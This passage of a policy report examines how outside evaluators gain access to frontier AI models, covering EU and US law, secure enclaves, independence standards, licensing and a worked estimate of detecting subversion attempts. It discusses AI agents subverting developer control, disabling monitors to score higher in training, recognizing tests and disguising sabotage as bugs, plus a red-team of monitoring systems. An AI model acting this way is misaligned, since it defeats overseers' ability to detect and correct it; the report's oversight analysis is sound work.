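|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public data | Researchers who meet the conditions | The Commission can fine it, and a German court has ordered access | The researchers |
| DSA, non-public data | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | The regulator rules on its objections | The researchers, within conditions set in advance |
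| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators whom the developer chooses | It must show compliance with the Act in another way | The evaluators, after a limited delay |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | — | The developer, subject to minimum contents |
| Government institutes' agreements | Institute staff | No penalty | Depends on the agreement |
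| White House Accord | Auditors whom the company hires | No legal penalty | — |

A dash means that the question does not arise or that the terms are not public.

### Objections to compulsory access

*Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the three companies challenged demands for data from the UK's communications regulator in October 2026, and that X called its request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. These companies can afford to comply but would prefer not to, so their complaints are weak evidence of the burden. Goanta and Iamnitchi provide better evidence, from the applicants' side. They found that an application takes time from lawyers and security staff, whose help few researchers can easily get, and that a poorly prepared application also uses up a regulator's limited capacity. A right of access to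 AI models would probably favor large universities and established evaluators in the same way. The burden on developers is easier to limit, because the AI Act's testing duties and the state laws apply only to the most capable models or the largest companies.

Security is a more serious objection to a legal right of access for AI than for social media. X was already selling the data it wanted to protect, whereas no AI developer sells a version of its best model without safeguards. Giving a regulator the source code also gives spies a second place to steal it from. But a law can require access while the model stays on the developer's servers.

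A harder problem is that evaluators who no longer depend on a company may depend on a government instead, and governments also welcome some findings more than others. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher funded by the institute can report honestly on cyberattacks without ever studying discrimination. A government may also take a company's side, as the American intervention for X shows. According to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues, the House committee published the names of European disinformation researchers, and the US has imposed sanctions on some people involved in enforcing the DSA. A right of access offers little protection against that kind of pressure. However, the UK institute's openness about its own testing accident suggests that a government body can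 be frank about its mistakes.

Legal definitions of risk also determine who has a right of access. X turned researchers away by reading "systemic risk" narrowly, until the Commission corrected it. California defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that helps to cheat a million people out of small sums over a year would probably fall outside that definition. Applicants for platform data under the DSA need not live in the EU, so Kenyan researchers who study scams in Kiswahili could apply, but they would have to show that their work helps to explain a risk in Europe.

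### Why a regulator's access does not replace a researcher's

The Commission can demand far more than any researcher can, but the public may learn little of what it finds. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* reports that the Commission generally presumes that evidence it collects in DSA investigations should stay secret. Under the AI Act, officials must likewise protect trade secrets and source code, and Article 92 does not require them to publish their findings. The Commission could order changes to a model because of an evaluation when outside scientists cannot check whether it was sound.

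Regulators also need outsiders to tell them where to look. The case against X drew on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts, and on a study of platforms' advertising archives by the Mozilla Foundation and CheckFirst, which had tested the archives on their own initiative. X objected that the study had not set out to assess X's compliance with the law. The Commission answered that it could use any relevant evidence and had relied mostly on its own trials. Independent researchers noticed the problem, and the Commission could then use its legal powers to confirm it and impose a fine. In AI, outsiders can look for problems only in released models, or where a developer has invited them.

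ChatGPT will soon come under Article 40 as well. In August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large search engine, because the DSA has no separate category for AI services. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers will then be able to request data on how ChatGPT contributes to systemic risks, such as records of what it tells people about an election.

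Researchers may find paragraph 12 of little use, because ChatGPT's answers are mostly not public. Their remaining route is paragraph 4, under which regulators had approved nobody by September. Paragraph 4 gives a right to data, and it doesn't clearly let researchers run new experiments on a model, fine-tune it or switch off its safeguards. But OpenAI keeps results from its own tests, and a researcher could argue that these are data about a systemic risk. If a coordinator agreed, OpenAI would have to hand over the results or persuade the coordinator that doing so would endanger its security or trade secrets.

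## Can access be arranged so that the developer does not control the result?

Regulators' powers over AI models are new and cover little of what happens inside a company before release, so deep access will depend mostly on agreements with developers for some time. A good agreement has to let outsiders examine a valuable and possibly dangerous model without anyone stealing it. It also has to keep the developer from deciding who examines the model, what they examine and what they may say. Many proposals for secure access solve only the security problem. If a developer picks the evaluator and edits the report, better security does not reduce its influence over the findings.

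### Access without a copy

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposes a middle course between publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone, and keeping the model entirely private. The model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through an interface that limits what they can do, as with commercial APIs. The developer can watch for misuse, add restrictions and cut people off. This control serves Shevlane's aim of making powerful AI safer to release, but it also makes evaluators who use the interface dependent on the developer.

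In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager asked what such an interface should offer outside researchers. They reviewed the kinds of access that published safety research had used and interviewed researchers about what they needed. Too little access often limited the work, but the access needed varied greatly between research areas. They recommended research APIs, which would give researchers more functions than customers get while limiting each project to the minimum access it needs. The Frontier Model Forum also wants assessors to receive only the minimum necessary access. The two policies could differ greatly in practice, depending on whether the researcher or the developer decides what is necessary.

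Some analyses need more than an interface with fixed functions. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model recognizes tests without saying so, which requires its activations. In a secure facility, the work could go like this:

1. The evaluator writes an analysis program and debugs it on an open-weight model.
2. The developer checks that the program does not try to send out the weights.
3. The program runs beside the closed model on a machine with no outside connection, and the evaluator studies the results on the premises.
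4. A reviewer checks the output, and only a short summary, such as a table of scores, leaves the building.

Limiting the size of the summary protects the weights very well. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. If the facility lets out one megabyte a day, smuggling out the whole model would take more than 5,000 years. But a training method that gives a company its lead may fit into one sentence, which an evaluator can remember. Secure facilities therefore protect weights much better than ideas, and they would not have removed Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research.

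A privacy-preserving query system can also hide the evaluator's test from the developer. Both sides load encrypted material into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. They agree beforehand on a program that releases only the agreed answer, and the hardware produces a signed record of what ran. Because the developer never sees the questions, it cannot train its next model on them, and the record shows that the same weights answered every question. The drawback is that if the answer looks odd, the evaluator has to negotiate another program before investigating. The record also doesn't show that customers get the same model, unless the product's servers produce a matching record.

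### Security frameworks and pilots

Developers and evaluators have lacked an agreed list of what could go wrong. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, held three workshops on the question in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI developers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sorted the risks into seven categories:

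- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login credentials
- access that persists after it should have ended

They then rated how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. For each risk, they listed technical, procedural or contractual countermeasures and specified whether the developer, the evaluator or both should carry them out.

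Google supported the project, and the report states that its views are not necessarily Google's. Developers have an obvious interest in discussions of access that focus on what evaluators might leak. Still, the framework could help evaluators. If a developer refuses access to activations "for security reasons", evaluators can ask which of the seven risks it means and why the matching countermeasure is not enough. The framework helps less when a developer simply prefers a different evaluator, because that preference is not a security risk.

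Pilots in 2026 showed that outsiders can work inside an AI company without evident serious harm. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of its kind. They argue that working on site can be more secure than working remotely, because the company can add physical controls. They also suggest that companies vet visitors, supervise them, keep them apart from other operations and restrict their next jobs, because visitors may overhear secrets unrelated to their work.

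Some of these security measures make evaluators less independent. An escort who protects trade secrets also sees which files interest the evaluator, and employees may not mention a problem while the escort is present. A company that vets evaluators to keep out spies can also reject researchers it finds difficult. An outside body could do the vetting, and escorts could report to a security team that has no say over the findings. A security rule that only the developer can apply needs more justification than one that a neutral party could apply equally well.

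### What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Among other conditions, the developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

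A checklist like this reveals some of the developer's influence, but its value depends on the questions. AEF-1's question covers anyone who works on the evaluation and "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this misses people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. For its acceleration assessment, METR could truthfully have answered "no" about the evaluator who had been in job talks with Anthropic. METR chose to disclose the talks, although the checklist question did not require it.

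Bak-Coleman also notes that the standard requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. More fundamentally, he argues that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. A few more questions would easily close the loopholes about employment, but an evaluator could disclose every financial tie and still hope that the developer invites it back.

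The Forum's open letter of September 18, 2026 goes further. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Besides the limits on business ties, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to:

- embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree
- give evaluators access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff
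- let them speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process
- protect them from retaliation, including through funding that would continue after an unflattering report

In principle, these conditions address every way dependence can skew the record. Having several evaluators makes it harder to select a lenient one, better access makes problems easier to detect, limiting redaction protects publication, and secure funding makes evaluators less afraid of offending a developer. But the letter still lets companies choose their evaluators and has no way to enforce its conditions. Several signatories lead organizations that would do this work, which gives them both relevant experience and an interest in the outcome.

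### Turning access into evidence

An evaluator can have access to a developer's offices and systems and still learn little about whether a model is safe. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There were also so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

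Claim-based assessment starts from the developer's claims about safety. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator's job is to verify or falsify those claims, so the access an evaluator needs depends on what evidence would prove them wrong. For example, a training task on which the model scored higher by disabling a monitor would disprove a claim that training did not reward the model for subverting its control. The paper lists the material for what it calls a training-run assessment: snapshots of the model during training, records of its attempts at training tasks, the tasks themselves, the reward signals, the example data used for fine-tuning, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

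This approach makes gaps in measurement easier to see. If the evaluator examined only a fifth of the training tasks, a reader can tell that the claim about all of training remains unproven. It also makes it harder to publish a reassuring report that avoids the question that matters. But a developer that writes the claims can choose ones that are easy to support. For example, a company that never looked could truthfully say, "We found no evidence that training rewarded subversion." The evaluator or a public standard should therefore help determine the wording.

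Readers also need to know how much an assessment relied on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is the best current practice and largely concerns a particular system's properties. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organization. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

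The levels leave the developer's control intact, but they could stop readers from treating a weak null finding as a strong one. They would work less well if companies advertised the label without explaining what it means. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, such as after a model update. This would prevent a company from indefinitely citing a good report on an older version.

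### Licensing, assigning and paying evaluators

Several US states have begun to license evaluators or to require audits. The laws use the term independent verification organization for a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues survey the legislation:

| Law or proposal | What it does | Must developers have an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 (September 2026) | Lets organizations earn an official designation | No |
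| Connecticut, HB 5222 (May 2026) | Starts a pilot with up to five organizations | — |
| Illinois, SB 315 (July 2026) | Requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | Yes |
| Ohio, HB 628 (proposed) | Would create a voluntary license | — |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Would require assessments by licensed organizations every six months | Yes, for large developers |

A dash means that the survey does not address the point.

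Licensing can exclude organizations that are unqualified or controlled by a developer, but the developer can still choose the most lenient of the rest. Illinois requires developers to be audited, but according to Charnock and colleagues the law has the developer "retain" the auditor, and the audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements. Auditors who want to be hired again next year will have much the same incentive to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

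The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. Because developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly, an auditor would have less reason to fear losing work over a harsh report. Auditors would still need the company's cooperation to see anything useful, so the clearinghouse would also have to set the terms of access and publication, and expel companies that broke them. Because the scheme is opt-in, an expelled company might lose only the reputational benefit of taking part.

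A clearinghouse, like a legal right of access, would make evaluators depend less on developers and more on the government. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and recommends private auditors under government oversight partly for that reason. Brundage and colleagues also suggest an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. If it also repeated a sample of evaluations, it would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat.

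Supporters of these institutions often point to older industries. Tech Policy Press published a plan to fund AI assessments that uses Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of steam boiler inspection, as its guide. Access to boilers was easier, since an inspector could examine one in a customer's factory without the manufacturer's permission, whereas the most sensitive records about an AI model never leave its developer.

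Public compute would only partly reduce evaluators' dependence on developers. If a government paid for a large computing center and gave evaluators free time on it, they could run thousands of long tests on open-weight models without needing a developer's permission or credits. They could not test a closed model there unless its developer deposited the weights. Public money could instead buy queries to closed models, which would end the dependence on donated credits and allow more trials. Like donated credits, though, purchased queries would not give evaluators access to unreleased models or internal records.

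### What bank examiners have that AI evaluators lack

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, which suggests a well-tested model. Both work among the staff, see confidential records and stay long enough to understand the business. Charnock and colleagues point to the laws behind on-site inspection in banking and nuclear power, which give inspectors powers that go well beyond a place to work on site.

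| | US national bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Law | Agreement with the developer |
| Scope | All the bank's affairs | What the agreement covers |
| Questions to staff | May question officers under oath | Interviews, in Apollo's case mostly with pre-approved employees |
| If the company refuses | Obstructing an examination is a crime | The evaluator may be able to report the refusal |
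| If something is wrong | The regulator can order changes, fine the bank or remove executives | The evaluator can make recommendations |
| Findings | Confidential | Public, subject to redaction |

Embedded evaluators lack two safeguards that bank examiners have. A bank cannot reduce the scope of an examination halfway through, as Anthropic did when it dropped one of METR's planned checks, and a regulator acts on the examiner's findings.

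AI evaluators can publish their findings, whereas examiners' reports are secret and customers usually learn of a problem only if the regulator takes formal action. Publicity is also AI evaluators' main way to put pressure on a developer. A developer's right to redact their reports therefore weakens them more than it would weaken an examiner, who can show the full report to someone with the power to act. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that fails. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are examples of company oversight bodies.

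Nuclear power offers a closer parallel to "employee-like access". US rules require a plant to give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees, and forbid its staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Draft rules would give the European Commission similar access to AI models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reports that the draft covers model weights, hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that a developer's employees have. These rules would settle much of the uncertainty about what the AI Act allows the Commission to demand, but independent evaluators would get the same access only if the Commission appointed them.

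### Sympathy with the company

Legal power does not prevent inspectors from becoming too close to the people they inspect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures before the financial crisis. His report described supervisors who deferred too much to banks, and one manager told him he had seen "capture" set in within three weeks on the job. These are impressions rather than measurements, but the supervisors had the powers that AI evaluators lack.

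AI evaluators may be especially susceptible to sympathy for the developer, because they often share a social circle and professional background with its safety staff and may want to work there one day. Someone who spends four months beside friendly, overworked engineers may come to see a missing safeguard as an understandable delay. They may be right, since insiders know things that can show some suspicions to be unfounded. It is hard, even for the evaluator, to tell whether such a judgment comes from better information or from sympathy.

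Kalkar and colleagues worry about a broader kind of capture. If embedded work at a few leading companies becomes what people normally mean by independent evaluation, evaluators may come to ask the questions that matter to developers and neglect those that matter to a hospital or school using the product.

Companies and evaluators can reduce the risk that embedded evaluators will sympathize with the developer, but the measures have drawbacks. Rotating staff limits friendships but loses the knowledge that makes embedding valuable. Cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for moves in both directions, make a future job less tempting but also make it harder to recruit people who understand the technology. Splitting the team has smaller drawbacks. Some members would collect evidence inside the company, and colleagues who have never met its staff would judge what the evidence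 shows. Those colleagues would need clearance to see confidential material and might miss context, but they could ask for it in writing.

### One safety claim under two agreements

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models tried to subvert the developer's control during internal use in the past three months. Apollo Research thinks every leading developer should be able to make a similar claim. The comparison below is invented.

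Under the developer-controlled agreement, the company picks and pays the evaluator. The company also supplies the logs of one group of AI agents and chooses which employees the evaluator may interview. It can redact anything that is not public, and readers might not learn what it removed.

In the strongest feasible design, a clearinghouse assigns two evaluators and pays them from a common fund. The evaluators publish the exact claim they will test, and what would disprove it, before they see any records. They work in a secure facility on the developer's premises, so the logs never leave. They draw their own random sample from the logs of all internal agents, follow up anything suspicious, and talk to employees in private. The developer can redact narrowly defined secrets for a limited time, and the evaluators say whether the redactions matter. The board receives the full report.

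An existing attempt at subversion reaches readers only if it is in the records that the evaluators examine, they recognize it, and the finding survives to publication:

chance that readers learn of an attempt = *c* × *r* × *s*

Here *c* is the chance that the examined records contain the attempt, *r* the chance that the evaluators recognize it there, and *s* the chance that the finding survives. Suppose there are no false alarms and an informed reader initially puts the risk that an attempt took place at 20%.

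| | Developer-controlled agreement | Strongest feasible design |
|---|---|---|
| Records contain the attempt (*c*) | 30% | 90% |
| Evaluators recognize it (*r*) | 60% | 75% |
| Finding survives to publication (*s*) | 67% | 95% |
| Readers learn of an existing attempt | 12% | 64% |
| Risk after a clean report | 18% | 8% |

A clean report under the developer-controlled agreement barely changes the reader's estimate. The better design more than halves the risk, from 20% to 8%.

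If the developer changed only one thing in this example, letting the evaluators sample from all the logs would reduce the risk most. The risk after a clean report would fall to about 14%, while improving only recognition or only publication would leave it above 17%. These results depend on the invented numbers, since the largest gain comes from whichever factor can improve by the largest proportion. A developer that already supplied all its logs but redacted them heavily would have a different weak point.

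The stronger design would still miss 36% of attempts. About 10% of all attempts are missing from the records, perhaps because nobody logged what the agent did. Evaluators see about another 22% but fail to recognize them, for instance because deliberate sabotage looks like an ordinary programming mistake. Only about 3% are lost between recognition and publication. Once this design is in place, improving logging and sabotage detection would therefore help readers more than further loosening the limits on what evaluators may publish. The design also cannot rule out that the developer deleted or falsified logs. Only the highest assurance level would exclude that kind of deception.
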